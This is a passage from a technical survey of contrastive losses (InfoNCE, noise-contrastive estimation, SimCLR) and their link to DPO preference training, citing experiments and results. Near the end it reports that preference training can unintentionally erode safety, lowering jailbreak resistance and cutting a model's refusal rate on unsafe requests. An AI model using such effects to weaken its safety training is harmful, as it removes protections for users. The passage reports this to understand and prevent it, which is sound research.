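A second neighbourhood contains the versions with one word missing. Two of the six, "Language is a delicate thing" and "Natural language is a thing", are still grammatical. Smith and Eisner conclude that deletions often do too little damage to be useful. They add that a model can learn to favour the complete sentence over the shortened ones without using the familiar parts of speech.

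The main experiment used 96,000 words from the *Wall Street Journal* and a dictionary listing the labels each word can take. The scores cover only the words with more than one possible label.

| Training method | Ambiguous words labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.1% |
| Contrast with one-word deletions | 59.9% |
| EM | 60.9% |
| Contrast with swaps of adjacent words | 74.7% |
| Contrast with all word sequences of the same length | 78.9% |
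| Training on labelled text (best model) | 99.5% |

Contrast alone did not produce the gain, because training with the deletion neighbourhood did no better than EM. Near misses alone don't explain it either, because the best neighbourhood contains every sequence of the right length, most of them nonsense. Smith and Eisner describe training on that neighbourhood as very similar to EM, so some of the advantage over EM may come from other differences between the models.

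The swaps were more useful when the dictionary was poor. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed all words occurring fewer than three times from the dictionary, so these words could take any label, and let the models use spelling. With the best setting for each model, accuracy over all words fell from 90.9% to 89.5% with swaps, but from 91.9% to 73.6% with same-length sequences. The difference was smaller when the researchers chose the settings without labelled data, with accuracy falling from 88.7% to 78.4% with swaps and from 87.1% to 73.2% with same-length sequences. A model that contrasts a sentence with all others of its length can succeed by learning which words are common, which does not help it label them.

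### Telling data from noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, deal with the expensive total in a more general way. Many models give each item a score that is proportional to its probability. Converting scores into probabilities means dividing by the total score of all possible items, which is often impossible to compute. Gutmann and Hyvärinen instead train a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise with a known distribution. With ν noise items for every real one, the probability that an item u is real is

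p(real | u) = p_data(u) / (p_data(u) + ν × p_noise(u))

Suppose there is as much noise as data (ν = 1), the noise has a density of 0.1 at some value, and three quarters of the items with that value are real. The data must then produce the value three times as often as the noise does, so their density there is 0.3. The classifier thus recovers an unknown distribution by comparing it with a known one, and the model learns the normalizing constant as one more parameter.

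Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, prove that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow, under mild technical conditions. One condition is that the noise can produce any value the data can take. They also recommend noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can tell very different noise from the data without learning much about the data's structure. For models whose probabilities already add up to one, noise with exactly the same distribution as the data gives estimates whose variance in large samples is 1 + 1/ν times the best achievable, or twice the best for ν = 1 and 1.1 times for ν = 10. Even a perfect classifier could only guess in this case, so high classification accuracy isn't a sign that the method has worked.

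A simplified form of the method became popular for word embeddings. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, learned an embedding for each word by predicting the words near it. An exact calculation would compare every prediction with the whole vocabulary, which had 692,000 words in their experiment. They instead used negative sampling, in which the model only has to distinguish a word that occurred nearby from a few random ones. For "France", the true word might be "Paris". They recommend 5 to 20 random words per true word for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones.

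Negative sampling leaves out the noise probabilities in the formula above. Mikolov and colleagues tested the embeddings on analogies such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?" With five negatives, negative sampling scored 59% and full noise-contrastive estimation 53%, each after 38 minutes of training. Using fifteen negatives raised negative sampling's score to 61% but took 97 minutes. Dyer (2014) explains in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling* that negative sampling matches the full method only if all noise words are equally likely and the number of negatives equals the size of the vocabulary. Otherwise the scores do not converge to correct word probabilities, so negative sampling is suitable for learning word embeddings but not for training a language model.

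### Deriving InfoNCE

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, went back to choosing one true item from a set. In their speech experiments, a network summarises a stretch of a recording as a context c and has to pick out what comes next. It sees N candidates, of which one is the true continuation and the others are random pieces of speech.

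Consider first how well an ideal guesser could do. The true candidate comes from the distribution p(x|c) and the others from the general distribution p(x). If candidate i is the true one, the probability of seeing this set is p(xᵢ|c) multiplied by p(x) for each of the others. Before looking, every candidate is equally likely to be the true one, so the guesser compares these products. Dividing each of them by p(x) for all N candidates leaves

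P(i is the true one) = [p(xᵢ|c) / p(xᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(xⱼ|c) / p(xⱼ)]

The ideal guesser therefore needs only one number per candidate, namely how many times more likely it is in this context than in general. This density ratio does not depend on how many negatives there are. A network can't compute the ratio directly, so it learns a positive score to put in its place. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true candidate's share of the total. In the form now common, the score is exp(s/τ), where s is the similarity of two embeddings and τ is a fixed number called the temperature:

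loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) ]

In this loss, called InfoNCE, s⁺ is the similarity of the anchor to the positive, and the sum covers the positive and all the negatives. With a single negative, the loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities. The loss in DPO, a method for training language models on preference pairs, has the same form.

Take an anchor whose similarity is 0.8 to the positive, 0.7 to one negative and 0.1 to another, with τ = 0.1:

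| Item | Similarity | exp(s/τ) | Probability | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.73 | 2.69, pulling closer |
| Close negative | 0.7 | 1,097 | 0.27 | 2.69, pushing away |
| Distant negative | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.0007 | 0.007, pushing away |

The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, using natural logarithms. As before, the force is the rate at which the loss changes, but now with respect to similarity instead of distance. According to *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020), the push on each negative equals its probability divided by τ, and the pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes. The close negative therefore receives about 400 (e⁶) times as much push as the distant one.

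### Why hard negatives teach most

In this example, removing the distant negative would barely change the loss, but removing the close one would cut it from 0.31 to about 0.001. A change to the weights can therefore reduce the loss mainly by better separating the positive from the close negative. Like the margin in the 2006 loss, the formula emphasises hard negatives automatically.

The temperature sets how strongly it does so. Wang and Liu trained networks at several temperatures on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and measured how well a simple classifier could use the networks' outputs. The middle column shows the effect of each temperature on the two negatives in the example.

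| Temperature | Push on close negative ÷ push on distant one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | about 5,300 | 71.5% |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 69.0% |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.6% |
| Equal push on all negatives | 1 | 48.1% |

Wang and Liu then kept the equal push but used only the negatives nearest to each anchor. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.3%, close to the best result in the table, even though the loss was much simpler. This is strong evidence that emphasizing hard negatives matters more than the exact formula.

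Speech experiments by van den Oord and colleagues suggest that harder negatives can improve what a network learns. After training the network, they tested how well a simple classifier could recognise 41 speech sounds from its representations. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 65.2% when they came only from the same recording as the positive. A likely reason is that the network can reject a different speaker by voice alone, but has to learn about the speech sounds when every candidate has the same voice. Similarly, Smith and Eisner's swapped sentences kept the same words, so the model had to learn about their order.

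A prompt with a right and a wrong solution has no equivalent of this weighting, because nothing gives the pair more weight when the two solutions are harder to tell apart.

### SimCLR and its ablations

The best-known use of InfoNCE for images is SimCLR. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) assembled it mostly from existing parts in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph in a batch of N. For every copy, the other copy of the same photograph is the positive, and the remaining 2(N − 1) copies are negatives. A batch of 8,192 photographs gives each copy 16,382 negatives. A simple classifier trained on the representations from a large SimCLR network reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a smaller, standard network trained entirely with labels. With a SimCLR network of that smaller size, accuracy was 69.3%.

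Chen and colleagues also ran many ablations, experiments that remove or change one part at a time. No single kind of alteration produced good representations, even though the network could pick out the positives almost perfectly. The best combination was random cropping with random changes of colour. With cropping alone, the network can match crops by colour. Increasing the colour changes from an eighth of the normal strength to full strength raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. It lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%, so stronger colour changes help contrastive learning by making it harder to match images by colour.

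More negatives helped mainly when training was short. After 100 passes through the data, large batches did much better than small ones, but the gap shrank or disappeared with longer training, which also gives the network more negatives in total. The choice of loss made a larger difference. InfoNCE reached 63.9%, and a margin loss reached 50.9%. Selecting fairly hard negatives for the margin loss raised its result to 57.5%, which closed only about half of the gap with InfoNCE.

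### Why false negatives do most harm

If the anchor in the example is a picture of a dog and the negative at 0.7 is a different picture of a dog, that negative is a false negative, meaning an item that training treats as a negative although it matches the anchor. The loss can't distinguish it from a true negative, so it directs more than 99% of the total push at the one item that should be close to the anchor. A false negative at 0.1 would do almost no damage. The same formula that makes hard negatives useful therefore makes false negatives harmful, and the harm grows as the network gets better at recognising matches. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes this as punishing the model for correct predictions.

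Random sampling guarantees some false negatives. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020) points out that the chance of drawing one equals the share of the data that belongs to the anchor's class. With 1,000 equally common categories, only about 16 of SimCLR's 16,382 negatives would show the same kind of object as the anchor, but a good network will place many of them among the negatives closest to it.

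Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* that a good negative should truly differ from the anchor and that the network should currently place it nearby. Without labels, the second requirement makes the first harder to meet. Their method gives extra weight to nearby negatives and subtracts an estimate of how much false negatives contribute, using altered copies of the anchor to represent false negatives. Compared with SimCLR, it raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on the image dataset STL10 and by 3 points on another, CIFAR100. On STL10, it needed 60 passes through the data to match SimCLR after 400. On CIFAR10, which has just ten categories, the gain was slight and disappeared when there were many negatives.

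Robinson and colleagues also kept increasing the emphasis on hard negatives, but accuracy did not keep rising. In a second version of the experiment, they used labels to choose true positives, which also made the correction for false negatives more accurate. Accuracy then rose with the emphasis until it levelled off. This suggests that the hardest negatives had been harmful because many were really matches, not because they were difficult.

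The same problem affects search systems, where the anchor is a query, the positive is a passage that answers it, and the negatives are other passages. Developers often use an existing search model to find wrong passages that look right. But according to *ARHN* (2026), the datasets are incompletely labeled, so some passages that nobody marked as relevant do answer the query. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) says it is highly likely that many of the highest-scoring "negatives" could be positives.

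One common remedy is to discard negatives that are suspiciously similar to the query. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a report on models that search page images, keeps only negatives whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. If the positive's similarity is 0.8, the limit is 0.76, so a negative at 0.78 is discarded. *RzenEmbed* (2025) instead compares each negative with the positive and leaves those that are too similar out of the sum in InfoNCE.

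These filters rely on similarity, which can't distinguish a match from a near miss. Raphael's faulty subtraction and a reworded correct one may both closely resemble the original solution, so a filter could discard the faulty one, which is more instructive as a negative, or keep the correct one, which is misleading. Telling them apart requires judging their content. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to check the hard negatives and relabelled the false ones as positives. This improved two search models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, and by 1.7 to 1.8 points on AIR-Bench, another test. Both are scored out of 100 on how well a system ranks its first ten results.

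Hard negatives give uneven results. *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026) tested several ways of choosing them for models that rank legal texts, and measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a relevant text always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On one dataset, negatives chosen by embedding similarity raised this score from 0.66 to 0.80. On another, they lowered every measure the study reports, and the best results came from periodically choosing new negatives as the model improved. A fixed list of negatives can go out of date because which ones are hard depends on what the model currently confuses.

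### What the loss learns

The derivation of InfoNCE gives one account of what a network learns from it, which van den Oord and colleagues express in terms of mutual information, here the amount that a context reveals about its continuation. They show that

mutual information ≥ log N − loss

where N is the number of candidates and the loss is an average over many sets. Lowering the loss therefore raises the amount of shared information that the scores are known to capture. If the averages matched the worked example, with three candidates and a loss of 0.31, the mutual information would be at least 1.10 − 0.31 = 0.79, or about 1.1 bits. The loss can't fall below zero, so N candidates can never establish more than log N. For SimCLR's 16,383 candidates, that is 14 bits.

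*Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) still presents this bound as part of the standard account, but the bound doesn't explain which representations will be useful. Chen and colleagues doubted that mutual information explained why contrastive methods work, and some of their results support the doubt, since a version of SimCLR that was better at picking the positive learned less useful features. It picked correctly 92.1% of the time, and its representations gave 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Another version picked correctly 87.8% of the time and reached 64.4%.

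Wang and Liu give a simple argument for why this can happen. Suppose all the dogs lie in one region of a map and all the trucks in another. If one dog and one truck swap places, along with their altered copies, the total loss is unchanged, because each picture is still next to its own copy and the map contains the same distances as before. The first map is clearly more useful, but any preference for it has to come from something other than the loss, for example the way the network processes images, or alterations strong enough to make two dogs look alike.

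Recent theory has moved towards these other influences. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses InfoNCE with a growing number of negatives as a way of matching the distribution from which training draws each anchor's positives with the distribution implied by the network's similarities. On this view, what the network learns depends on how pairs are sampled and not only on the loss, as the title suggests. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) studies the gap between the loss on a finite set of training anchors and the ability to find similar items in new data. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) proposes correcting the InfoNCE formula with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. In InfoNCE, the largest values are the similarities of the positive and the hardest negatives to the anchor.

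## Preference pairs: training on the better and the worse of two outputs

Preference tuning often needs only one negative for each anchor, whereas InfoNCE can use thousands. Each preference pair consists of a chosen output and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method for training on such pairs, uses the InfoNCE loss with a single negative and a different score.

To see this, take InfoNCE and keep one negative. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the positive and the negative, meaning their similarities to the anchor divided by the temperature:

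loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) ]

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s⁺) leaves

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(s⁺ − s⁻))) ] = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the earlier example, the positive and the close negative have scores of 8 and 7, so the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31. Scores of 108 and 107 would give the same loss.

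### How DPO arrives at the same formula

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from human judgements instead of embeddings. Earlier methods have people choose the better of two answers, then use these choices to train a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer a number r. These methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). If the rewards differ by 2, the person picks the answer with the higher reward 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high rewards while keeping it close to its starting point.

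Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The best compromise between earning reward and staying close to the start has an exact formula:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the adjusted model gives to that answer. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The positive number β sets how strongly the method penalises moving away from the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

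r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Write y_w for the chosen ("winning") answer and y_l for the rejected ("losing") one, and let π be the model in training. The DPO loss is then

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

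The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is InfoNCE with one negative, where the score of an answer is β log(π/π_ref). Here π is the answer's probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability before training. The log-ratio is positive if the answer has become more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if its probability is unchanged.

At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Each pair's gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(score difference). This weight is 0.5 at first, falls to 0.12 once the chosen answer leads by 2, and rises to 0.88 if it trails by 2. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the model's output degenerate. InfoNCE also concentrates on hard negatives, but here the score that determines hardness measures only how the model's probabilities have changed since training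 began, so two nearly identical answers start with the same weight as two completely different ones.

### What carries over from contrastive learning

Several later papers make the link between DPO and InfoNCE explicit. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO as the two-answer case of an InfoNCE-type loss that can also use numerical ratings of many answers. *SemPA* (2026) treats both losses as ways of picking the top item in a ranking, scored by embedding similarity in InfoNCE and by the log-ratio in DPO. *InfoPO* (2025) and *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) derive DPO using mutual information.

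*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) explains why a log-ratio is a natural score. If the rejected answers come from the reference model, the ideal InfoNCE score reflects how many times more likely an answer is among the chosen answers than among the reference model's own. Van den Oord and colleagues derived the same kind of density ratio for speech. The match between the formulas is more certain than this interpretation, because many datasets take their rejected answers from other models.

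The main change is that the negative in DPO is an answer to the same prompt that was judged worse, rather than a random other item. SimCLR treats an altered copy of a picture as a positive, whereas *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) uses the model's answer to an altered picture as the rejected answer. Another difference is the use of a reference model. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that noise-contrastive estimation trains a model to tell real text from noise, which any reasonable language model can already do. The preference loss instead trains the model to tell them apart better than the reference model does.

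DPO can also use more than one negative. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) pair one good answer from an existing dataset with up to 16 answers that the model wrote itself. Some of the model's answers may be just as good, so the researchers compare embeddings and, for general chat, draw negatives only from the quarter least similar to the good answer. In one experiment, DPO raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of 10, from 6.78 to 7.06 with one unfiltered negative, 7.28 with one filtered negative, 7.39 with eight and 7.41 with 16. Ordinary preference pairs gave 7.22. Filtering therefore helped more than adding negatives, which also increased the number of training pairs. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, goes further and compares a group of attempts at once.

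### Three bold sections preferred to two

A model trained with a contrastive loss may improve because it learns from the good answers, rather than from the comparison with worse ones. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations by using chosen answers that are no better than what the model already writes. They propose that such pairs can still improve the model if the chosen answer is better than the rejected one, a quality gap they call the "delta".

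In their first controlled experiment, the researchers measured quality by counting the bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, writes 5.9 sections on average when a prompt asks for bold sections. The researchers had the model write answers with a specified number of sections and checked the counts with a program. They then trained it either to imitate these answers or, with DPO, to prefer answers with one number of sections over answers with another.

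| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three sections lowered its section count, but training it to prefer them to answers with two sections raised the count more than tenfold. The last two rows show the controls. Training on reversed pairs lowered the count, and training on pairs with equal counts barely changed it. The increase therefore came from the difference in section count and from which answer was preferred, rather than from DPO alone.

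The model trained on these pairs also overshot, since 81 bold sections are far more than a reader would want. In one answer about graph theory, the count rose from 5 to 89, with single words such as "must" and "have" in bold. The pairs showed that three bold sections are better than two, but none showed that 80 are worse than six. The loss doesn't set a limit either. In the 2006 loss, a dissimilar pair has no further effect once its distance reaches the margin, but −log σ keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap between the scores grows. Training the model to imitate nine sections also led to overshooting, though far less, so the comparison is not the only possible cause.

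### Useful training data from weaker models

The same pattern appeared with ordinary measures of quality. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and removed all answers from models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average score on eight standard tests from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For a larger Llama model with 8 billion weights (8B), imitation lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5.

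Another experiment trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family, so the preferred answers were no better than what it could already produce. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it again depends on which answer in each pair is preferred.

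Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale. Tülu 3, a family of models with a public training recipe, used preference data from strong models, some with 70 billion weights or more. Another strong model, GPT-4o, chose the best answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts and the same 8B starting model, but Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. No judge compared the answers, because the larger model's answer always counted as better.

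| Model | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (wrote rejected answers) | 44.2 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (wrote chosen answers) | 64.0 | 63.1 | 57.5 |
| 8B model before preference training | 71.3 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| 8B model trained on the Qwen pairs | 78.6 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| 8B model trained on the Tülu 3 pairs | 80.4 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

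Training on the cheap pairs worked as well on average as training on the expensive ones. The result for instructions is stronger evidence than the result for mathematics, because the trained model followed instructions much better than either of the models that wrote its data. Both Qwen models, though weaker on average, were already better at MATH than the model they helped to train. Pairs from two small Llama models provide a cleaner test. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, training on these pairs raised the 8B model's score from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored 75.7% and the model that wrote the rejected answers scored 44.4%.

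One of the Qwen pairs resembles Raphael's subtraction. A pupil called Dani brings 30 cupcakes to a class with 24 pupils present, a teacher and an assistant. The chosen answer subtracts 26 and gets 4, while the rejected one leaves out the two adults and gets 6. In other pairs, some chosen answers contain more detail, and some include a chain of thought where the rejected answer gives only the result. Geng and colleagues found no single kind of difference common to all the pairs.

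The labels were also noisy, since the smaller model sometimes wrote the better answer. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it agreed with the labels based on model size 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a similar average of 62.9. Training can tolerate such errors because it combines the effects of many thousands of pairs. A wrong label could do more damage in a prompt that shows only one or two pairs.

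### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this result for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts inputs into two classes. In their setting, each classifier is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between it and a perfect classifier's arrow. Two teachers label the data, and the student is trained to prefer the stronger teacher's labels to the weaker one's, which moves the student's arrow along the difference between the teachers' arrows.

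Each teacher's vector is part truth and part error. The stronger teacher's vector contains more of the truth, so subtracting the weaker teacher's vector leaves a positive amount of truth even if both teachers are poor. The subtraction also leaves errors, which do the most harm when they point in the same direction as the student's own. This is rare because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

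For example, let the perfect classifier be (1, 0, 0, 0), and give each of the others an error in a different dimension:

- student: (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), which is 79.5% accurate
- stronger teacher: (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), which is 70.5% accurate
- weaker teacher: (0, 0, 1, 0), which is 50% accurate, no better than guessing

The difference between the teachers is (0.6, 0.8, −1, 0). Adding a fifth of it to the student gives (0.92, 0.16, −0.2, 0.6), which is 80.4% accurate, so the student improves even though both teachers are less accurate than it is. Adding half of it gives an accuracy of 78.6%, lower than at the start, because the teachers' errors have built up. Training therefore helps only for a limited time, as the runaway bold sections also suggest.

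The proof covers most pairs of teachers, under the assumption that their errors are random. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of pairs will improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Real language models learn from overlapping data, so their errors are unlikely to be this independent. The proof shows that a student can improve by learning from weaker teachers, but it can't be used to predict which pairs will work.

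### When a quality gap does not help

Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap in quality should be by forming 21 sets of pairs from the answers of seven Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the trained model's own, improving them further brought little benefit. Imitating answers, by contrast, improved the model only when they came from a stronger one.

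Two sets of preference pairs made the model being trained worse. Their chosen answers came from the 72B model and their rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model. The chosen and rejected answers were both much better than the trained model's own, and it became less likely to produce either during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

A pair can also teach a difference that nobody intended. The best Qwen recipe lowered the 8B model's average score from 90.1 to 74.7 on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The researchers attribute the drop to Qwen 3B being easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1), so that training the model to prefer Qwen 3B's answers made it less safe. Tülu 3's own data also lowered the average, to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause.

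### Wrong answers preferred to right ones

In mathematics, the obvious difference in quality between two solutions is whether they reach the right answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference explains the benefit of training on preference pairs. They took one model's solutions (Nemotron-4B) to the same 3,500 problems and formed four kinds of pairs: right preferred over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. They used DPO to train a larger model, Nemotron-8B, on each kind separately.

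All four kinds of pair raised accuracy in mathematics, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Training the model to prefer right solutions to wrong ones helped most, as expected, and training it to prefer one wrong solution to another helped least. Even training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones helped. On science and engineering questions, accuracy ranged from 56.6% (wrong preferred to right) to 57.3% (right preferred to wrong).

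Training on reversed pairs, with the wrong answer marked as chosen, still improved the model by at least 0.8 points, compared with 1.9 for the usual pairs. Putting the right answer on the chosen side therefore accounts for at most 1.1 points of the gain. If the model mainly learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, reversing the labels should have made it worse, as it did in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to the signal but does not dominate it, and that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning.

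To find out which qualities matter, they had another language model rate solutions on five of them:

- factuality: whether the solution uses the values and conditions in the problem
- strategy coherence: whether the overall plan makes sense
- step coherence: whether each step follows from the one before
- computational precision: whether the calculations are free of slips
- signal-to-noise: how much of the text does useful work

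The researchers then took 16,500 pairs, each with a chosen solution from a strong model and a rejected one from a weak model, and trained only on those with the largest gap in one quality. Selecting by step coherence most consistently gave the best or nearly the best results. On hard mathematics problems, training on 5,000 selected pairs came within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set. However, the qualities are difficult to separate, since the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence and the 1,000 with the largest gaps in strategy coherence overlapped by 87%.

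Reasoning quality doesn't fully explain the results with reversed pairs either, because correct solutions probably have more coherent steps on average. Part of the gain may be unrelated to the contrast. Practice on mathematical text could help whichever solution training favours, and Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing version of the model from each run, which can raise scores slightly by itself. Training on pairs of two correct solutions also helped, whereas training on pairs with equal numbers of bold sections did not change how many the model wrote. A gain after training on preference pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the intended difference, unless training on the reversed pairs does clearly worse.

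The results gave more support to the broader claim about weak data. Training Nemotron-8B to prefer a 7B model's solutions over a 3B model's, without checking the answers, improved it about as much as training it to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. When the 3B model still wrote the rejected solutions, using progressively stronger models to write the chosen ones made little difference in mathematics but steadily improved results in science and programming.

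### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The DPO loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is −5 for the chosen answer and −25 for the rejected one. The scores are then −0.5 and −2.5, which differ by 2, so the loss is −log σ(2) = 0.13, down from 0.69 before training. But a log-ratio of −5 means the chosen answer is about 150 times (e⁵) less likely than before training. The loss fell only because the rejected answer became less likely by a much larger factor.

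Since probabilities add up to one, other answers must have become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied which answers gain probability. In their simplest experiments, they use DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which contains a statement, and the model's answer is one token indicating whether it agrees. The table gives the largest drop in probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

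| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |

The first case is harmless because the model still agrees. In the third case, training the model to prefer one way of disagreeing over another makes it more likely to agree.

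Razin and colleagues trace this to the list of numbers that represents each token in the model. In a made-up example, the first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with No at (−1, 0), Never at (−1.2, 1) and Yes at (1, 0). If No is preferred and Never is rejected, training moves the model's internal state along No minus Never, which is (0.2, −1). Tokens that point the same way gain. The same calculation as for the similarity of embeddings gives 0.2 for Yes and −0.2 for No, so Yes gains on No, ignoring changes to the token representations themselves. No and Never both express disagreement, so the subtraction almost cancels it out, and the small remainder happens to favour Yes.

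The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers, aiming to make it refuse more unsafe requests. The model already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After training, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

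They address this by removing pairs whose two answers the model represents too similarly. To compute a pair's CHES score, they add up the model's internal states over all the tokens in each answer, then measure how closely the two totals point in the same direction, relative to the size of the chosen answer's total. When they trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, sets with higher scores always led to a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen answers. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than the common alternative, adding an imitation term to the loss.

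Another approach is to change the loss so that more than the difference between the scores counts. Chen, He and colleagues blame the falling likelihood on InfoNCE's relative scoring and return to noise-contrastive estimation, which judges each answer separately. With r_w and r_l for the two scores, their loss, called NCA, is

loss = −log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

In the example, scores of −0.5 and −2.5 give an NCA loss of 1.25, while 0.5 and −1.5 give 1.06. DPO gives both cases the same loss, but NCA gives a lower loss when the chosen answer has become more likely. NCA also stops pushing r_w up once σ(r_w) reaches 2/3, where the terms with r_w are lowest. In the researchers' experiments, NCA kept the chosen answers from becoming less likely and beat DPO in mathematics and programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the falling likelihood of chosen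 answers as a known failure of DPO, and shows how to select NCA instead in TRL, a software library for training language models.

### Pairs made by revising a draft

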